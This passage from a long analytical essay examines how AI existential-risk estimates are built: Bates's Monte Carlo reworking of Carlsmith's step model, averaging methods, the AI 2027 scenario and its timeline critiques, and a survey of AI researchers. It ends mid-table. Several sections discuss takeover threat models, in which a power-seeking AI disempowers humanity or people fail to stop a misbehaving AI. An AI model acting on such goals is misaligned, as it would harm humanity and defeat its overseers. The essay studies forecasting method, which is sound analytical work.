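| AGI gets inputs that let it cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
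| Its power grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Carlsmith's report has no step about deliberate tasks. Bates added it to separate AI that escapes control from AI that somebody misuses.

He then had a computer pick one of the survey answers to each question at random and multiply the six. It did this 5,000 times, usually combining answers from several people. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, shows how uncertainty about a calculation's inputs affects its result. Around half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

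The results cluster near zero because one low draw is enough to make the whole product small. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw can't raise that total, even if it is 100%.

### The empty galaxy

Bates borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which used it to explain why people see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate how many civilisations there should be, multiplies factors such as the fraction of planets that develop life.

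Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Someone who uses the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gets a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

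The average in the toy example is still 100 civilisations after the random draws, but a few very crowded galaxies raise that average, and the median is only about 9. Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern with realistic inputs. Their mean was 27 million detectable civilisations and their median 0.32, and they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%.

This works for aliens because the question is whether any exist, which an average number of civilisations can't settle. Bates quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. With AI risk, people want to know the chance of catastrophe. If God flipped a coin and destroyed humanity on heads, the average risk would be 50%, and 50% would also be the right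 credence in doom.

### What error bars do to the average

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The four equally likely products are 98.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 0.01%. Their average is 25%, exactly what someone would get by using 50% for each step and ignoring the error bars. This is true for any number of steps and any distributions, as long as the doubts about the steps are independent:

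mean(X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ) = mean(X₁) × mean(X₂) × … × mean(Xₙ)

Error bars change the median, which is 0.99% in this example. They can also raise the mean if the doubts about the two steps are linked. If both steps are at 99% or both are at 1%, with equal probability, the average product is 49%.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not a median or an arithmetic mean. To calculate it, one converts each of the n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For 1% and 99% this gives 50%, because the odds are 1/99 and 99, which cancel out. Pooling each step this way and then multiplying gives 25% again. But the geometric mean of odds of the four products is only 2.6%, because multiplying has pushed three of them close to zero and the high one isn't enough to offset them.

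The same thing happened in the survey. Bates worked out most of the figures below in replies to commenters.

| What to do with the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Pool each step by the arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Draw answers at random and multiply, then take the arithmetic mean of the results | 9.7% |
| Draw answers at random and multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds of the results | 1.6% |
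| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

Switching to arithmetic means for the individual steps nearly halves the original 18.7%, before any error bars are added. The random draws alone leave the estimate at 9.7%, and taking the geometric mean then cuts it by a further factor of six. Keeping each person's answers together and taking an ordinary average gives 17.3%, close to Bates's starting figure and to the Future Fund's 15%.

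### One number for one choice

In the comments, Bates compared AI risk to a house that a bad electrician may have wired. Suppose the house is worth $200,000, and the chance that it burns down this year is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. New wiring costs $20,000 and removes the risk. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 15.5%. The geometric mean of the odds is √(1/99 × 30/70), or about 0.066, a probability of about 6%.

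An owner who uses 15.5% expects to lose $31,000 by leaving the old wiring and so replaces it, while an owner who uses 6% expects to lose about $12,000 and leaves it. If 200 people own such houses, 100 of each kind, then on average 1 of the safer houses and 30 of the others will burn down, or 15.5% of the total. The owner who used 6% has therefore accepted an average loss of $31,000 to save $20,000 on new wiring.

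For a single choice that depends on the chance of an event, the right figure is therefore the arithmetic mean of the possible risks, each weighted by how likely it is to be the true one. A commenter showed that Bates's results conflict with his headline figure of 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs. If those runs represent worlds we might live in, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total risk.

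Bates answered that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his argument was about distributions. He thought any single figure would mislead, just as an average of slightly fewer than two legs per person would mislead a tailor. That is a fair defence of showing the whole distribution. But the essay also presented 1.6% as the community's best guess, and Bates agreed that almost everyone in his survey had put the risk higher.

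The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining forecasts from several people who have each weighed all the evidence. A very low forecast may reflect knowledge that the others lack, and in two large tests on past forecasts this method beat the arithmetic mean. People still dispute it as a general rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, has also argued against always using the geometric mean. Most of the 5,000 results in Bates's simulation aren't anyone's considered forecast, because the computer made them by mixing several people's answers.

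The arithmetic mean has its own weakness, because the top of the distribution can determine it almost entirely. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a cosmologist so unsure about a threat that she puts a 1% chance on each of 100 ranges, from between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ up to between 10% and 100%. Her median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but her mean is about 0.4%, nearly all of it from the top range. The arithmetic is right, but she has no evidence for the 1% she gave that range, so an estimate with wide error bars can be as careless as a single number.

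### Shuffled answers

A commenter objected that a person's answers to the six questions are correlated. In the commenter's example, Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, so their totals are one in a million and 94%. Someone who can't tell which of them is right should say 47%, the average of the two. Drawing each step's answer separately adds imaginary people who agree with Aida about some steps and Bjorn about others, which lowers the mean to 2.6%. Bates preferred 0.4%, the geometric mean of Aida's and Bjorn's odds, because 47% barely reflects how small Aida's estimate is. For that reason, 0.4% describes their disagreement better, though it is a worse guide to a choice.

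Bates warned in the essay that linked answers could break the method. In his reply, he reported that the links in his data were stronger than chance but mostly involved the alignment step, and judged that they didn't change his conclusion. His own figures suggest they matter more than that. Ten of the 42 people gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those ten gave 14 of the 19 such answers. If the computer shuffles these answers among everyone, the share of totals containing at least one rises from 24% to about 37%. Sandberg and colleagues also assumed unlinked factors, but tested two possible links, such as life spreading between planets, and found only a modest effect.

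The result also depends on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

Others repeated Soares's objection to long chains of steps. Random draws make the problem worse, because a respondent who sets one step's probability too low also lowers other people's totals. Bates replied that critics should publish a model with several routes to disaster, and that he hadn't found such a model with numbers. He had also merged some steps to leave four, which made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

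His other claim, that we probably live in a low-risk world, needs a further assumption. The spread of the survey answers shows how much people disagree, but Bates treated it as the probability of living in one kind of world or another. As another commenter pointed out, two people can answer 50% for different reasons. One may think the outcome depends on pure luck in 2040, and the other that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second person believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, but their survey answers are the same.

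### What the spread is good for

A distribution is still useful to someone who can learn more before acting. If the owner of the badly wired house knows only that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, they will pay $20,000 for new wiring. If an inspector can tell them which it is, they will pay the $20,000 half the time, and the other half they will leave the wiring and expect to lose $2,000. The average cost is then $11,000, so the inspection is worth up to $9,000. An owner who knew that the risk was exactly 15.5% would have no reason to pay for an inspection.

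Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. To see what would help most, he compared the runs with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. The most informative question was whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that already had some power. If their chance of stopping it was about 60% or more, the risk was usually low. His experts also differed most from everyone else on this question, giving the AI a 76% chance of success, compared with 57% for the whole group.

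His method finds the questions on which people's answers vary most, but research may not be able to settle them. A more direct approach is to ask people what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that did this with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk over the next century. The project looked for findings by 2030 that would most change the estimates of the sceptics and the worried participants.

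The Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022, before it could judge its contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest as a "spiritual successor", and Bates's essay won a third prize of $25,000. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the judges chose from 135 entries and didn't endorse every argument in the winning ones. Schukraft added in the comments that the winning entries, as a group, hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

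### Trees with the reader's own numbers

Later projects have tried to make such models easier to challenge. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds on Carlsmith's report and argues for stating uncertainty as probability distributions. As a precedent, it describes a dispute in California over old offshore oil platforms. A model made explicit the assumptions and options of the 22 organisations involved, 20 of them then agreed on one plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously. But most inputs to a model of AI risk have to come from opinion, whereas much of what matters about an oil platform can be measured.

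In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, published an online map on which users enter their own probabilities. The team's leader, Sean Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that it is a tree whose branches can't overlap. The user chooses a danger, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and splits the possible worlds into those where AI makes it more likely and those where it doesn't:

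P(danger) = P(AI worlds) × P(danger, given AI worlds) + P(other worlds) × P(danger, given other worlds)

Someone who assigns an 80% probability to AI worlds, with a 20% risk in them, and a 20% probability to other worlds, with a 5% risk, gets a total risk of 17%. The tree splits further on whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or from several, whether a single dominant AI has any internal model of the danger, and whether it expects its own actions to cause that danger. The last split includes the case of a capable and otherwise well-meaning AI that makes a mistake, which the team had barely considered before drawing the tree.

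Because the branches add up, this design avoids the low totals that come from a long chain, but it has its own bias toward 50%. A tree with 50% in every box gives a total of 50%, however many branches it has. The map's reset button sets every value to 50%, so a user who leaves most of them alone will end up with a total near 50%.

Users can also enter ranges. One setting calculates the best and worst cases from the ends of every range. The other, which Herrington recommends for most purposes, treats those ends as the 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a Monte Carlo simulation with independent draws. Assuming independence can make the final range too narrow. Suppose two equally likely branches each have a risk of either 10% or 50%. The total is 30% half the time if the two risks are independent, but it is always 10% or 50% if the same unknown fact decides both. The mean is 30% either way.

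The map can show how much settling one input would narrow the final range, which is close to what Bates wanted from his distributions. Another tool compares two people and shows how much each one's total would change if they accepted the other's number for one branch. In Herrington's example, persuading someone that a world with several dangerous AIs has a 15% risk of catastrophe instead of 10% raises their total by 2.2 percentage points. The site also has ready-made sets of numbers for prominent people, but an AI guessed these from their public statements, and the people haven't endorsed them.

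Commenters liked the exercise but disputed the choice of branches. One thought it irrelevant whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another commenter's estimate depended mostly on whether countries agree to a strong ban. Herrington replied that the term "AI" also covers simple systems, such as an automatic missile detector with control over retaliation, and that any shared structure will include parts that some people find meaningless. A user who thinks a ban matters most has to work out its effect separately and then adjust the numbers on several branches by hand.

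## AI 2027: one dated story taken from a wide distribution

Carlsmith, Bates and the philosophers behind the survival stories all estimated the probability of an outcome and left the course of events vague. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, instead published *AI 2027*, a dated story in which a company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's members also publish probability distributions for the story's milestones, and these are so wide that the story is only one of many that fit them. Many readers nevertheless took the year in the title as the group's forecast.

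### How the team wrote it

The team included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They extrapolated trends, ran about 25 war games and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, in which he got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips.

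The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, take over much of its coding in 2026 and surpass its best programmers in March 2027. They then speed up OpenBrain's research so much that the company has superintelligence by the end of the year.

The authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They first wrote a race that ends with human extinction, then added an ending in which the company slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Only the first ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next, so having two endings doesn't mean the authors thought them equally likely. The second isn't especially happy either. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel, sums up the team's earlier prediction as either extinction or an irreversible concentration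 of power.

Separate research supplements support the story's dates. One, the timelines forecast, estimates when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. Another, the takeoff forecast, estimates how quickly AI would go from there to superintelligence, a step that takes most of 2027 in the story.

### The likeliest year and the median

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI's arrival was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of a model that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the project, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team did not change the year in the story. By the time it came out, 2027 was the team's "modal (most likely) year", and the authors' medians were later.

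In *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give their distributions and the combined view of forecasters from the company FutureSearch for the arrival date of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

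| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts allow for things that the models leave out. Lifland added years to his forecast partly because he thought his own models might be flawed. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's forecasters pointed to government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that those companies won't make superhuman coders their top priority.

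A story has to happen in some year, and the most likely year is a natural choice for a best guess. Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the most likely year because he gave weight to much later dates, including at least a 10% chance that nobody would have one by 2050. He therefore thought it at least as likely as not that the story's central event would happen three or more years later than in the story.

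Writing a story by choosing the most likely outcome at each step can produce a date earlier than the most likely date overall. Suppose two breakthroughs must happen in sequence, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely length for each gets a two-year story. That total has a probability of only 16%, while the most likely total is four years, at 33%.

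The team did not report its medians very prominently in 2025, and newspapers later confused them with the year in the title. When the project published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Guardian* and several other outlets compared the old mode with a figure from the new model that was closer to a median. Some also presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The team wrote to the publications and later reported, in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that only one had replied and that it denied any mistake.

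### From 15 minutes to ten years

The simpler of the two timelines models extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The model starts from the time horizon of the best public system of March 2025 and estimates how long AI will take to reach the time horizon of a superhuman coder.

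| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 working years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
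| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, the second of which comes from few data points. Lifland required such a long horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He thought an AI would need to handle six-month projects in a real company, and that this corresponded to about ten years on METR's scale.

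Going from 15 minutes to ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, takes about 16.3 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the total is 73 months, which ends in spring 2031. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula for n doublings is:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This gives 37 months for 16.3 doublings, ending in spring 2028. Reaching Jurkovic's lower requirement takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months at a constant pace and 29 months at an accelerating one.

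The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It also includes the speedup that AI gives to AI research along the way, which shortens every path. In a Monte Carlo simulation like the one Bates used, Lifland's inputs gave a median arrival date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, and about a 55% chance of arrival by the end of that year.

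The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts later, when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as coping with huge codebases and working without feedback. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Eighteen of those months come from a time-horizon calculation, and most of the rest come from much rougher judgment.

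### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger and computational physicist who devised the humble cosmologist, published a long critique of these models. The critique is mostly about how the models work, and less about the dates.

Critics mainly attacked the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches every possible time horizon, including a trillion years, by the end of 2028, even if AI could manage only one-nanosecond tasks today. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still in 2026.

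titotal also showed that METR's data can't identify the right curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. For the second model, the team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it and ran on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. And a graph that the team had shared as a picture of its prediction didn't come from the model at all.

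Run backwards, the model also implied that AI research was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. Much of the discrepancy came from a bug. In the team's example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway between those two points, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months.

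The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. According to the team's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, all the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected median was close to Lifland's overall estimate of 2030, which he had given because he didn't fully trust his models.

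The team defended the accelerating curve, and now thinks it should have given it a probability above 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches one. The team also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires few new skills, because long projects mostly draw on the same abilities to plan and correct mistakes. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, titotal argued that AI learns from examples, and that far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. The team's argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration began at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right rate.

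Lifland and titotal disagree most about what to do with a weak model. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on one, and recommends plans that work however AI develops. Lifland answered that some decisions depend on a date whether people estimate one or not. For example, someone who goes to law school is in effect betting that AI won't take over legal work soon. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. Both positions are compatible with using the model to show that 2027 was possible. The critique weakens the 55% figure more than it weakens that claim, because a bug and choices that the data couldn't settle had a large effect on the figure.

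The team chose 2027 based on Kokotajlo's earlier judgment, before it built most of the model, so the critique doesn't directly refute the story. It also means that readers who thought the date came from the model overestimated the support for the story.

### Grading the story

Because the story contains many dated figures, its authors can compare its pace with that of real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

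| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The single figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which baseline is used. Averaging by type of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph that titotal had criticised.

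The measure closest to the story's plot is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's own AI research. Uplift was far behind the story's forecast, and a writer at the blog Second Thoughts argued that this mattered more than benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo answered that the team had lowered its estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, so uplift had started lower but was rising about as steeply as expected. If he's right, the rate of increase supports the story's mechanism, but the team still got the starting point wrong, and nobody outside the companies can observe uplift directly.

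Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Some of the increase may come from a change in the questions they used. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for the coding test, which the story got very wrong.

The story's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events closely, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", did not. In that chapter the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of either. The story had China's best AI about six months behind America's, while the real gap was about four months according to one index. The team also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have weaker security than the story's OpenBrain and can't keep out current AI agents.

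FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists real events that resemble the story's plot. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and its developer later keeps a dangerous model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations after its hacking skills emerged the same way. Other matches are looser. In the story, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers", whereas the Pentagon declared the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, until a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch's writer admitted that a forecaster can't really score a story for accuracy, and moved the company's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

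Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* and the leaders of AI companies predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

### How the medians moved

The AI 2027 team's median forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. During that period, the team replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

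| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

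Kokotajlo attributed his longer timelines in 2025 to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Lifland lengthened his timeline by two years in July because of the corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He added another two years in November after seeing early results from the project's new model.

New evidence about coding brought the dates forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three new AI systems to the data, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months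 at his new pace.

In August the team added two more methods, based on revenue and on uplift. The simple version of the uplift method takes the speed-up that AI gives to coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level for an automated coder at 20. After subtracting 1, going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. His starting value lies between Anthropic employees' own estimate of 4 and the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in a study it believed was biased low. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 would delay the date by a year.

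All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him a little more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices. In the update, the team also specified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. It had previously been unclear about this, so part of the difference between old and new dates may come from a change in what was being forecast.

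The biggest move came in November 2026. METR, which had seen internal data at Anthropic, estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. They now think that at some point in 2027 a company will probably have AI that can replace all its human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

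Less than three months earlier, the team's most aggressive distribution had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise that large is evidence against the model as well as for earlier dates, and the team was not sure what had gone wrong. The surprise would be much smaller if the true value were near the bottom of METR's range. But all of these dates fall easily within the range Lifland gave in April 2025, from 2026 to after 2050, so a reader who relied on that range instead of the title would have had little to correct.

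Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are updating too quickly. METR measured how far AI has automated AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often agree that AI research will soon be automated, but they think progress will then slow because AI can't easily collect data in other fields. METR's report doesn't address whether progress will slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found many other sceptics, but Christiano now thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

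### What the grades test

The grades are a fair test of the near-term trends, because revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons have definite values, and the authors wrote down in advance predictions that could have been badly wrong. But people can agree on these trends and still disagree about everything after them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean than about how fast scores will rise.

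A commenter on the Second Thoughts post described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work and then everything else. If the first proves accurate, that is weak evidence for the second, because people who expect AI to stall in early 2027 made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a takeoff like the one in the story. If the revenue figures were equally likely with or without a coming takeoff, Bayes's rule leaves that probability at 20%. If AI-driven acceleration by late 2026 was three times as likely with a coming takeoff as without one, learning of it raises the probability to 43%. METR's estimate is therefore much better evidence for the middle of the story than any number of correct revenue predictions. Lifland has argued that more such evidence will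 appear before the takeoff, if people look for it.

The two endings depend on what a superintelligence would want and whether people could stop it, and no benchmark for 2025 measures either. Even a grade of 100% for pace would mean only that the world had reached, on schedule, the point where the endings diverge. The project's published distributions cover dates and speeds. Kokotajlo says he doesn't follow his own P(doom) closely, but he thinks bad news about governance and good news about technical safety have roughly cancelled out since 2022.

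### AI 2040: a plan in the form of a story

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote the project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July, for a different purpose, to describe what they think should happen. In this story, which they call Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if it breaks the deal. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

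The team describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", so a low chance that governments will adopt it doesn't count against the story's accuracy. The team does predict what would follow adoption, so the relevant probability is how likely those results are if governments carry out the plan. Someone could give adoption a 5% chance and still think the plan would probably work if adopted. Critics who want to show that the plan is bad have to dispute that conditional probability.

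The team thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. It doesn't know when in that range this will happen, so it wants governments to act soon. The story's date of 2030 is again one date from a wide distribution.

The team wrote the plan as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. This is close to Kahn's reason for writing scenarios. One reader, Tóth Csaba, used the story's detail to test the plan. He thought the story assumed that political leaders would come to see AI as the AI safety community does. He also asked why a government that alarmed would leave superintelligence to private companies when it could take them over. If he is right, the conditions that would make a deal possible would also change what happens after it, and the team's prediction would have to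 start from a world in which the state owns the laboratories.

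## Asking many people for one number: the researcher survey and the forecasting tournament

Carlsmith and Bates split the risk from AI into steps, and the AI 2027 team described a whole course of events. Two well-known projects, a 2023 survey of AI researchers and a 2022 forecasting tournament, took the simpler approach of asking many people for the probability of the outcome itself. People often quote a single figure from each project, although the individual answers varied enormously.

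### Why the same answers give 5% and 16%

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated from the same data that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

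Suppose seven researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is about 16%. If the most worried of them switches from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to about 20% and the median stays at 5%. Nobody can answer below zero, so there are no equally extreme low answers to pull the mean back down. In the real survey, the most worried 5% of respondents gave at least 70% each, so they contributed at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

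Very late answers can also skew the mean in surveys about dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked experts for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of matching people at most work. The median answer was 2040. The mean was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is more useful to someone who trusts every respondent equally and has to make one choice, for the same reason that the owner of the badly wired house should use the arithmetic mean. Someone who thinks the 70% answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median. Neither figure shows how much the respondents disagreed. Saying that "researchers put the risk at 5%" suggests that they agree, but 47% of the people who received this question gave at least 10%.

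Many respondents who gave a substantial probability of disaster were also optimists. Of all respondents, 68% thought that AI able to beat people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

### How the wording moved the answers

Grace and her colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different wordings, so differences between the groups' answers should come mainly from the wording. The table combines their results with figures from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

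| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
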